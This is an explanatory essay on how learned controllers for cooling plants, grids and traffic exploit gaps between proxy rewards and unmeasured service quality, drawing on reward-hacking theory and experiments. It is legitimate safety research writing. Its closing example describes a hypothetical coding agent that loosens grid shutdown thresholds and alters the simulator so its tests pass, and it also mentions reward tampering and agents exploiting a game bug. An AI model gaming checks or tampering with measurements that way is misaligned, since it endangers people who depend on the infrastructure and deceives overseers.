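# Reward design and unmeasured service quality in learned controllers for infrastructure

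## Learned controllers, rewards and service quality

Cooling plants, power grids and communication networks need constant small adjustments, and for most of their history engineers have written the rules for those adjustments by hand. A learned controller is a control program that gets its decision rule from training, on recorded data or in a simulator. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a number, the reward, at every step and gradually learns behaviour that produces more reward. For infrastructure, the reward usually covers quantities that meters already record, such as energy use, temperature, power line load or data throughput. The people who depend on the service also care about things that meters record badly or not at all, and a controller can increase its reward while those things get worse.

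### The control loop in a chiller plant

A chiller plant cools a large building with cold water. Fans blow indoor air across coils carrying the water, which cools the air and condenses some of its moisture. The warmed water returns to the plant, where large refrigeration machines called chillers cool it again and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran on two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites already had a conventional rule-based program, called the baseline controller. In a three-month trial at each site, the two controllers ran on alternate days, and the learned controller used about 9% less energy than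 the baseline at one site and 13% less at the other.

Every five minutes, the learned controller takes in sensor readings of temperatures, water flows and which machines are running. The plant had 176 readings available, and the engineers kept 50. From these the controller computes an action, a list of twelve numbers. Some set how many chillers, towers and pumps should run, but most are setpoints, which are target values for simpler, lower-level controllers. If the setpoint for a chiller's outgoing water is 44°F (6.7°C), a low-level feedback controller keeps adjusting the machine to bring the sensor reading to that target. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this arrangement for plants of this kind. The learned controller therefore works as a supervisor. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement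 Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems, note that such a supervisor usually makes decisions much less often than the controllers beneath it.

The chiller does less work when the water it supplies is warmer. In the plants simulated in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026), chiller efficiency rose by roughly 3% for each degree Celsius of warming. But warmer water also carries away less heat per litre, so the pumps had to push more of it through the coils, and beyond a certain point the extra pumping and fan power cancelled the gain. The best setpoint changes with the load on the building, so a fixed rule can miss some of the possible savings.

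At the end of the five minutes the controller receives its reward, which in the two live plants was the negative of the energy consumed. The system's neural networks, retrained daily on the accumulated data, forecast how much energy each possible action would lead to. At each step the controller compared up to 100,000 candidate actions, discarded those it forecast would break a limit, and usually took the one with the lowest forecast energy use. In 5% of steps it tried a promising action with a less certain forecast, to learn from the result.

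In the vocabulary of the field, the readings at time *t* are the state $s_t$, the twelve numbers are the action $a_t$, and the rule that leads from states to actions is the policy, written $\pi$. The return is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over time. It is a discounted return if later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect, either on its own actions or on later sensor readings. Slightly simplified, the problem that Luo and colleagues gave their controller was:

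$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y\quad\text{and}\quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le u$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return up to the horizon $T$, among those that keep every action between the bounds $x$ and $y$ and keep some function $c$ of the coming readings (such as the highest temperature at one sensor) below the limit $u$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a kilowatt-hour saved ten steps later counts about a third as much as one saved now. In practice, the engineers dropped the discount because facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand. They had the controller look fifteen minutes ahead.

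The campus and the commercial complex needed 59 such limits on actions and 24 on later readings. A program can guarantee that it keeps to the limits on actions, since it chooses them, but keeping to the limits on readings depends on a forecast that may be wrong. Much of constrained optimisation deals with that difficulty. Most operators also add an override, a fixed rule outside the learned controller that replaces its action when a reading crosses a set threshold. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one on the heating network of a research factory in Germany. If the water temperature in the buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85°C while production is running), the old control rules take over until it returns.

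### The specification gap and its two causes

The formula does not refer to the people in the building. Only the constraints do, so much depends on what those constraints include. A service quality dimension is any aspect of the service that users or operators care about, such as temperature, humidity, noise, fairness between tenants or the life of the equipment. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which occupants rated poor air quality and lack of natural light at 9 out of 10 for their effect on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature at 8. The true objective is everything that people want from the service, weighted as they would weight it. The reward actually in use is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true objective. The specification gap is the difference between the true objective and what the reward and constraints state.

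Humidity in the chiller plant shows how a gap arises. Suppose the managers set limits on room temperature but don't consider humidity. The controller learns that slightly warmer water saves energy. Warmer coils condense less moisture out of the air, so the rooms stay at 23°C but become clammy. Humidity is an unmeasured dimension if the building has no humidity sensors, or if their readings are too rare, coarse or late for the controller to use. Alternatively, every room may have a sensor that logs humidity once a minute, but neither the reward nor any constraint uses the readings. The rooms feel the same to occupants in both cases, but engineers can close the second gap by rewriting the specification, while for the first they need new measurements before they can rewrite it.

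A reward can omit a dimension of service quality without creating a gap if another part of the specification covers it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated air-handling unit whose reward depends only on room temperature, while an override blocks any action that would raise carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The specification therefore covers air quality, at least as far as carbon dioxide represents it. Without the override, the same reward would leave a gap of the second kind, even though a working sensor measures carbon dioxide.

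Luo and colleagues give what is probably the most useful explanation of why competent people leave things they can measure out of a reward. A facility manager can look at a situation and say whether something is wrong with it, but has great trouble listing in advance, in mathematical form, everything that could be wrong. The managers at the two sites had never had to do this before. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives designer error, hard-to-measure sources of value and the cost of engineering as reasons for omissions. It also contains a proof that optimising an incomplete objective can, under certain assumptions, push true value arbitrarily low. Some quantities are also hard to price. In the German heating network, Lademann and colleagues could put electricity, gas and maintenance into euros, but security of supply and wear have no obvious price, so somebody has to choose a weight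 for them. If the weight is too small, the controller can still neglect that dimension even though the reward includes it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting.

A related shortcut is to measure a broad concept with one number. *PIRS* (2026), a paper on rewards for building energy management, criticises a common approach that ties comfort to a single variable, and warns that a poorly designed reward can unintentionally sacrifice comfort for energy savings.

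### Dimensions that are partly measured

Most practical trouble probably arises when a sensor measures service quality only partially, because a partial measurement is easily mistaken for a full one.

People sometimes calculate a quantity that no sensor measures. In one field installation that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the operators derived the heat going into each room from the total for the whole unit and the size of the inlet pipe. This method would give a radiator clogged with sludge the same figure as a clean one.

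A site may also have too few sensors. Each storage tank in the German heating network has three thermometers, at the bottom, middle and top. The water forms layers, with hot above cold, and three readings are not enough to determine accurately how much usable heat a tank holds. Lademann and colleagues add that most industrial sites have less instrumentation than theirs.

The comfort term in *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for learned building controllers, can hide poor conditions in a single room. It takes the squared difference between actual and target temperature in each zone and averages over all zones. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but in a building with twenty zones, a single room that is 4°C off target still adds about the same penalty as every room being 0.9°C off. Most people would not notice a 0.9°C error, but the person in the room that is 4°C off certainly would.

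The combined heat and power units in the German network wear out faster if they start and stop often. Sensor readings taken at the moment of a start show none of this damage, which only becomes apparent later, when a unit needs repair. Engineers therefore penalise starts and short runs as a proxy for wear.

Other sensor readings drift over time. Luo and colleagues found chillers whose own sensors read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where a limit of 45°F applied. Their controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. This was legitimate and saved energy, but it was safe only because the main sensor was the accurate one. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the building would have received water at 47°F while the records showed it within the limit.

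Finally, the data can leave out some users. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring all roads is too costly, and so pushes congestion onto local streets, where drivers' delays aren't measured. In a traffic simulation, they tested a reward that covered speed only near a merging point. Controllers trained on it did worse on the true objective, a mix of commuting time and smooth driving.

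### Reward hacking and other failures

Researchers have several overlapping names for what happens when a controller exploits a gap in its reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising a proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order. In one of its examples, a robot has three equally important rooms to clean. If only the attic earns reward, a policy that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the attic and the bedroom earn reward and only the kitchen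 is missing, no such reversal is possible. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, though the paper shows that this is rare.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) has the most convenient definition for infrastructure. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than some base policy. If the base policy is the baseline controller, a learned controller is reward hacking when its optimisation for the proxy leaves people worse off overall than they were under the old rules.

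Papers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats them as synonyms and then lists specification gaming as one of six types of reward hacking, while *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) follows Skalse and colleagues in separating reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. Both terms also suggest a clever trick, which the clammy office does not involve. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe it better in their discussion of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where they write that an objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". The controller gives up humidity control for a small saving because its objective does not penalize poor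 humidity control.

Two other kinds of failure can look similar from outside. One is poor training. An early version of the controller at Luo's sites ignored its own actions when forecasting energy use, because the baseline controller had produced most of the data and hardly ever varied its settings. The early version did the specified task badly, and better data helped. The other is operation under conditions unlike the training data, as when mineral scale builds up in a heat exchanger over months and a cleaning then changes the chiller's efficiency overnight. Both failures can occur when the specification is sound, and both tend to worsen the measured score too, so somebody is likely to notice. A specification gap remains even when training is perfect and conditions are familiar, and a better-trained controller will, if anything, find the clammy setting sooner.

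The third is tampering, in which the controller interferes with the measurement itself, for example by corrupting a sensor or the memory that holds the reward. Its boundary is less clear. Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering as a distinct challenge, while Skalse and colleagues count it as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction somewhat imprecise. The case of the chillers set to 47°F was not tampering, because the controller did not interfere with the sensors. A controller that learned to blow cold air at the thermostat while the rest of the room stayed warm would be harder to classify.

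### Why a decline can go unnoticed

Operators often judge a controller by the same measurements used in its reward and constraints. Luo and colleagues reported energy savings and the share of time that readings stayed within their limits, and they concluded from the second measure that occupants were as comfortable as before. That inference is reasonable if the limits cover what makes people comfortable, but neither measure would have shown a decline in something the limits did not cover.

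The old rules make this easier to miss. A baseline controller that always sends out water at 42°F dries the air as a by-product. For years the energy and temperature figures are good and the air is comfortable, so nobody sees a reason to measure humidity. Then a learned controller optimises those figures and removes the margin that kept the air dry. The figures stop indicating comfort at about the time people begin to rely on them to judge the new controller. Amodei and colleagues discuss this under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

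An oversight metric, a quantity that people monitor but keep out of the reward, can restore some independence. Zhao and colleagues needed such metrics in their simulated plants because the learned controller quickly found and exploited any model error that provided physically impossible free cooling. Judged by the energy score alone, exploiting these errors looked the same as skilled control. They exposed the errors by also reporting each controller's unserved cooling demand and highest supply temperature. These numbers are easy to report in a simulator, but in a real building someone has to suspect the problem first and then pay for the sensor.

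## Why better measured results can mean worse unmeasured quality

A controller whose reward counts electricity use but not humidity can raise its reward by drying the air less, but only because this saves electricity. More generally, when the measured and unmeasured parts of a service draw on the same limited resource, cutting the unmeasured part is one way to improve the measured part. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off, which can be used to work out how far it can go and what would stop it.

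### A model with a limited budget

The model describes the world as a list of numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$. Each number measures an attribute that people care about, on a scale where higher is better, so energy use would appear as energy saved. The true objective is a function $U(s)$ that rises whenever any attribute rises. A second function, $C(s)$, represents physical limits, and a state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so it works like a budget that every improvement draws on. No attribute $s_i$ can fall below its minimum value $b_i$. $U$ and $C$ are continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps.

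The designer picks some, but not all, of the $L$ attributes and writes a proxy objective $\tilde U$ that depends only on those. The controller then changes the state gradually, within the physical limits, until the proxy reaches its highest attainable value (or grows without end, if it has none). The model assumes nothing else about the controller, which could use reinforcement learning or any other search method.

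Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content, where people care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. When the proxy covered revenue and engagement quality, the true objective rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy covered.

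A building can serve as a smaller example. Let $e$ be energy saving, $t$ temperature compliance and $h$ air quality, which nobody measures. None of them can fall below 0, and the building's equipment limits them to

$$e^2+t^2+h^2=75.$$

Because the attributes are squared, each further point uses more of the budget than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 takes 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15. The true objective is $e+t+h$. The controller maximises $e+t$, and for simplicity it keeps $e$ and $t$ equal. Under the old rules the building sits at (3, 3, 7.55), with excellent air and mediocre results on the two attributes the managers measure.

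| State $(e, t, h)$ | Proxy $e+t$ | True total $e+t+h$ | Air quality lost per further point of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 7.55) | 6 | 13.55 | 0.40 |
| (4, 4, 6.56) | 8 | 14.56 | 0.61 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 3.81) | 11 | 14.81 | 1.44 |
| (6, 6, 1.73) | 12 | 13.73 | 3.46 |
| (6.12, 6.12, 0) | 12.25 | 12.25 | no limit |

The building does improve at first. When it reaches (5, 5, 5), people have lost 2.55 points of air quality and gained 4 points of other things they want, and the total is 15, the highest possible under the limit. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls, and the building ends up worse than it was under the old rules.

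The last column explains the shape. If $e$ and $t$ each rise by a small amount $d$, they use about $4ed$ more of the budget, so $h$ has to fall by about $2ed/h$. The proxy rises by $2d$, so each point gained on it lowers air quality by about $e/h$ points. That loss is small while air quality is high and grows steeply as it falls, so most of the damage comes very late. At (6, 6, 1.73) people are still slightly better off than they were at the start, but the final quarter-point of proxy takes away all the air quality they have left.

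Even a well-run trial can therefore go out of date. Suppose the managers survey the occupants after three months, when the building happens to be near (5, 5, 5). The occupants will truthfully report that conditions have improved. If the controller keeps learning after the survey, that result is no longer evidence of current conditions.

### How far the trade can go

Theorem 1 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* applies when the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it covers. If the state settles at some point $s^*$, every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits is at its minimum value there, so $s^*_k=b_k$.

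Suppose, for contradiction, that some omitted attribute $k$ has settled above its floor. Lowering it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ frees part of the budget, because $C$ rises with every attribute. Because $C$ is continuous, the freed budget is enough to raise some attribute $j$ in the proxy by a small amount $\delta$. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than $s^*$, since the proxy rises with $s_j$ and does not depend on $s_k$. But the controller brings the proxy to its highest attainable value at $s^*$, which is a contradiction, so no omitted attribute can settle above its floor.

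Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be bad. If a room is still pleasant with air quality at its floor, reaching that floor does little harm. Theorem 2 covers the harmful case. For any level $u$ of the true objective, however low, fully optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to bring the true objective down to $u$ or lower if two conditions hold.

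The compactness condition requires that, for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Informally, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The floor condition requires at least one omitted attribute to have a sufficiently low floor, and how low depends on $u$ and the proxy.

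The argument extends the proof of Theorem 1. Under the compactness condition, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ to people is closed and bounded, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new score is higher than that of any state worth $u$ or more, so a controller that reaches the maximum must end in a state worth less than $u$. This step works only if the omitted attribute is still above its floor. If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee fails too, because a controller can then raise at least one incomplete proxy as high as it will go while the true objective keeps returning to some acceptable level.

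Compactness is hard to check directly, so the paper offers a more practical test based on what it calls sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the value that people get from spending one more unit of the budget on attribute $i$. The compactness condition holds if this value shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows, provided that $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that improving an attribute never becomes almost free. In the building example the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. Under the old rules, a unit of the budget is worth about 0.17 when it goes to energy and 0.07 when it goes to air, so moving some of it from air to energy is the right decision at first.

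### Which conditions real infrastructure meets

Most physical systems probably meet the compactness condition. A building cannot save more energy than it uses, and temperature compliance cannot exceed 100%. Gains in the measured attributes are therefore limited and could not make up for sufficiently bad air. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since engineers tend to find the easiest savings first.

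The assumption that attributes always compete for the same budget is less reliable. Both proofs require every loss in an omitted attribute to allow a gain in something the proxy covers. Fresh air fits this well, because fans use electricity and outdoor air needs heating or cooling. But a noisier pump does not necessarily use less energy than a quiet one. When degrading an attribute does not improve the proxy, the reward favors neither degrading nor protecting it. Trade-offs can also run out. Once every room is within its temperature band all day, the controller cannot improve compliance further by sacrificing something else, though it can still save energy that way.

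Infrastructure differs most from the model's worst case in its floors, the minimum levels set by rules or equipment. A building code may require a minimum flow of fresh air per person. An interlock, a rule built into the equipment to prevent an unsafe state, may stop a fan before a coil freezes. In the model, each of these raises some floor $b_k$. If a code keeps $h$ at 3 or above, the controller in the example ends at about (5.74, 5.74, 3) with a total of 14.49, which is better than the old rules achieved. People end up as well off as before when the floor is about 1.48. A code can therefore prevent a net loss without setting a perfect floor, but the floor has to be roughly right.

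Theorem 1 still applies after the code has raised the floor, and it implies that air quality will settle at exactly the legal minimum. In the example building, air quality was 7.55 under the old rules and is now 3. Nobody has broken any rule, and the total has gone up, but a tenant with asthma may well prefer the old arrangement.

A floor also protects only the quantity it covers. A limit on carbon dioxide does not restrict humidity, noise or pump wear. Legislators and equipment makers write limits mainly for dangers they already know about, and the dimensions that a reward omits are likely to have no limit either.

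The model's remaining assumption is that the controller pushes the proxy to its maximum. Real controllers stop well short of that. The one that ran the two live chiller plants could change only twelve settings, each within fixed bounds, and it looked fifteen minutes ahead. In a regulated building with a controller like that, an unlimited loss of true value is very unlikely, and the plausible outcomes lie somewhere in the middle rows of the table. An energy saving of 9% or 13% is compatible with any of those rows.

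### The same trade-off among human workers

Economists have long studied this problem in workplaces, where an employer often gives a worker several tasks and can measure the results of only some of them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) develops a model that can explain why employers sometimes pay fixed wages even though they have good, objective measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

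Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, summarise the result and apply it to AI. The best incentive for a measurable task depends partly on how it affects effort on tasks the employer cannot measure. The employer may therefore do better to reward the measurable task less strongly than it could. Their example, which comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is a teacher. If pay depends on test scores, the teacher will spend more hours on test preparation and fewer on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary gives weaker incentives overall but does not cause that shift.

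Whether harm follows depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard distinction. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes additional effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier. The teacher's two activities are substitutes because they draw on the same hours, just as energy saving and air quality draw on the same budget in the example building.

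Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI designer may sometimes do better to weaken or omit the reward for an easily measured outcome if other important outcomes cannot earn any reward. Their example is a self-driving car, which may need a weaker reward for speed for the much less reliable reward for cooperative driving to have any effect. In the building, a reward that stopped growing once $e+t$ reached 10 would remove the incentive to go past the best point. But nobody could work out the number 10 without knowing something about $h$.

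The comparison with workers has an important limit, because workers respond to more than what their contracts reward. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, out of habit, professional pride or fear of dismissal, but if a controller's reward is the same whatever it does, nothing in that reward favours one action over another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference with a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. The worker walks around a vase in the way, although the contract does not mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A robot with the equivalent reward knocks the vase over. Plant operators also supply missing terms when they notice that a lobby feels clammy and turn down the chilled water without being told to. This unwritten work may be part of what a learned controller replaces.

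Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that conflict can arise even though a controller, unlike a worker, has only the objective its designer gave it. They accept that this difference looks critical, but argue that as soon as the stated reward differs from what people value, improving one can reduce the other. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument, applying multitask theory to AI agents as a common foundation for the experimental results on reward misspecification. It treats AI as a special case because the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. This transparency helps somewhat in infrastructure, because anyone who can read the reward function can see that it omits humidity, whereas an employer may not know which parts of a job a bonus scheme neglects.

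### When an omission does no harm

Unmeasured quality sometimes rises along with measured quality. On a muggy day, a controller rewarded for cooling a room to its target temperature will usually dry the air too, so leaving humidity out of the reward does no harm until energy savings start to dominate.

Harm also depends on how well the old system ran. The example building started with its budget fully used, so a gain in one quality required a loss in another. Suppose instead that it started at (3, 3, 5), perhaps because the old rules heated and cooled the same air at the same time. The squares add up to only 43 out of 75, so the controller could move to (5, 5, 5) without changing air quality, raising the total from 11 to 15. Even if it went all the way to (6.12, 6.12, 0), the total of 12.25 would still be higher than before. Air quality would be as bad as it could get, but because the baseline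 was poor, this would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires people to be worse off than they were under a base policy.

However, slack only makes it possible to save without lowering air quality. The objective $e+t$ gives the controller no reason to eliminate waste before cutting air quality, so it will take whichever saving it finds first.

Skalse and colleagues ask a more general question, which is when a proxy can never mislead. Take two reward functions that give a policy $\pi$ expected returns of $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$. They are hackable if the set of available policies contains a $\pi$ and a $\pi'$ such that

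$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In the building, the proxy and the true objective rank the old rules and the fully optimised controller in opposite orders. The controller scores higher on the proxy, 12.25 to 6, but lower on the true objective, 12.25 to 13.55.

Their main theorem is that if the set includes all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each one multiplied by how often the policy leads to it, so it is linear in those frequencies. The frequencies that different policies produce fill a region of space, and a linear function divides that region with parallel contour lines. If the contour lines of the two rewards point in different directions, they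 cross, and near any crossing there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not prevent this, because those policies also fill a region.

With a finite set of policies, there is always some proxy that is safe without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, but small changes in the weights can make it unsafe. In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that values each room at 1 is safe. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, now worth less than the kitchen at 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. In this example, a designer can safely leave out or blur details as long as they matter less together than any single thing the reward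 includes.

The theorem shows only that an incomplete reward almost always leaves room for things to go wrong. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts cases where some behaviour would be very good for people but score badly on the proxy. Training is unlikely to find such behaviour, and missing it leaves nobody worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that things do go wrong under full optimisation and certain conditions. Neither result gives the odds for a controller of ordinary ability on an ordinary task, which have to be estimated by experiment.

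### Experiments with nine proxy rewards

Pan and colleagues carried out the first systematic experiments in 2022. They used simulators of road traffic, a city's COVID-19 response, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator they defined a true reward and one or more flawed substitutes, with nine substitutes in total. They trained controllers on the substitutes and scored them on the true rewards. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, varying the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and used size as a rough measure of ability.

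They sorted the flaws into three types: misweighting, ontological misspecification and scope misspecification. In an ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of travel time to represent congestion. In a scope misspecification, the proxy covers too small an area or period, as in the city that monitors only its highways.

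| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
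| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain network size and true reward dropped sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Anyone who upgrades a controller in steps and watches for trouble may see no sign of a transition in the results just before it.

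The clearest case is a simulated motorway merge. A learned controller sets the acceleration of self-driving cars as they join human-like simulated drivers from a slip road. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with a seemingly similar measure, the average velocity of all vehicles. Controllers with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little, but those with larger networks learned to keep the self-driving cars stopped on the slip road.

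In an invented example, 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 23 metres per second, so the average speed is 23. If it stops for good, the other 19 continue at 25, and the average over all 20 cars is 23.75. The proxy, average speed, is higher even though one car never reaches its destination. Similarly, a reward that averages comfort over all the rooms in a building can be high while one room is cold.

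Pan and colleagues checked whether the pattern depended on network size alone. In the traffic simulator, they kept the network fixed and rounded each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a step size. With smaller steps, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. With a flawed reward, finer control of a valve or setpoint may therefore not be the improvement engineers would normally expect. In the COVID-19 simulator, more testing gave the controller more accurate information about infections, which tended to reduce the true reward slightly without a clear effect on the proxy.

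They also varied the length of training, using the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward, much as in the building example. The main results list this proxy among the four harmless ones because larger networks did no damage there. The count of five out of nine therefore depends on what one varies and is not a general failure rate.

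Perhaps the most useful finding for operators is that optimising a proxy can do harm even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 simulated runs, for controllers early in training and again for fully trained ones. It was usually strongly positive, even in cases where optimising the proxy did harm, and was negative only for the merge with average velocity as the proxy. Correlations were lower after training than before. So if comfort and the proposed reward have always moved together in years of records from the old rules, that is weaker evidence about a new controller than about the old rules.

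In one of the harmless cases, measured and unmeasured quality rose together. The proxy in Riverraid rewarded staying alive and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the ordinary game score, which players normally earn by destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they flew so much better that they survived far longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, which raised the true score. Some controllers, though, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

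### Later work, and the objection that the settings are artificial

Other researchers have since used these environments, mostly to test remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the simulators and configurations from the earlier papers, including the merge with average velocity as the proxy. It describes how optimising the pandemic proxy, which again leaves out political cost, leads to a policy that keeps lockdown at a high level even when infection rates are low. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses the merge and pandemic environments. These papers are a useful check that the original setups weren't a quirk of one laboratory's code, but they are weak as replication because new teams trained new controllers on largely the same simulators with the same gaps. A fault in a simulator would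 carry over into every paper that uses it.

The more serious objection is that the researchers wrote both rewards and therefore decided in advance what would count as harm. In the insulin simulator, for example, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the point of view of a patient who has trouble paying. With prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, they found that larger networks reduced the patient's risk but cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* and *Repairing Reward Functions* reverse this, with health risk as the true reward and money as the proxy. Most people would probably find the later version more natural, and many would not call the original result a failure.

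The pandemic result is open to a similar complaint. The larger networks in the 2022 experiments brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse on the true reward only because it included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. Whether that makes the policy worse depends on how much weight the penalty deserves. But building managers face the same question outside simulators when they weigh energy against humidity, and they usually have to answer it without even a rough number for one of the two.

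It is also true that most known examples of reward hacking have done little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept this and add that designers can typically fix the objective once they see the problem. Their concern is what happens as systems become more capable. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed objective based purely on outcomes, and they ask how much information the designer has to put into the proxy $\hat r$ about the true reward $r^*$ to keep the expected result above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

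$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The term on the right, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Here $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and spread of the true reward when an agent optimises an objective unrelated to what people want. The fraction depends on $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the requirement grows by a factor of a million, because the designer in effect has to supply a long list of acceptable alternatives.

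The result assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption fits a cooling plant poorly, because a room at 23.1°C is worth almost the same as one at 23.0°C. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the fraction can stay large even then. For a controller with a dozen settings in a familiar plant, however, many groups of outcomes are easy to reach, so the fraction should be close to one and the bound easy to satisfy. Their infrastructure example involves a far more powerful system, an imagined coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so the tests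 still pass. A controller that can only move setpoints between fixed bounds cannot change the shutdown thresholds or the simulator.

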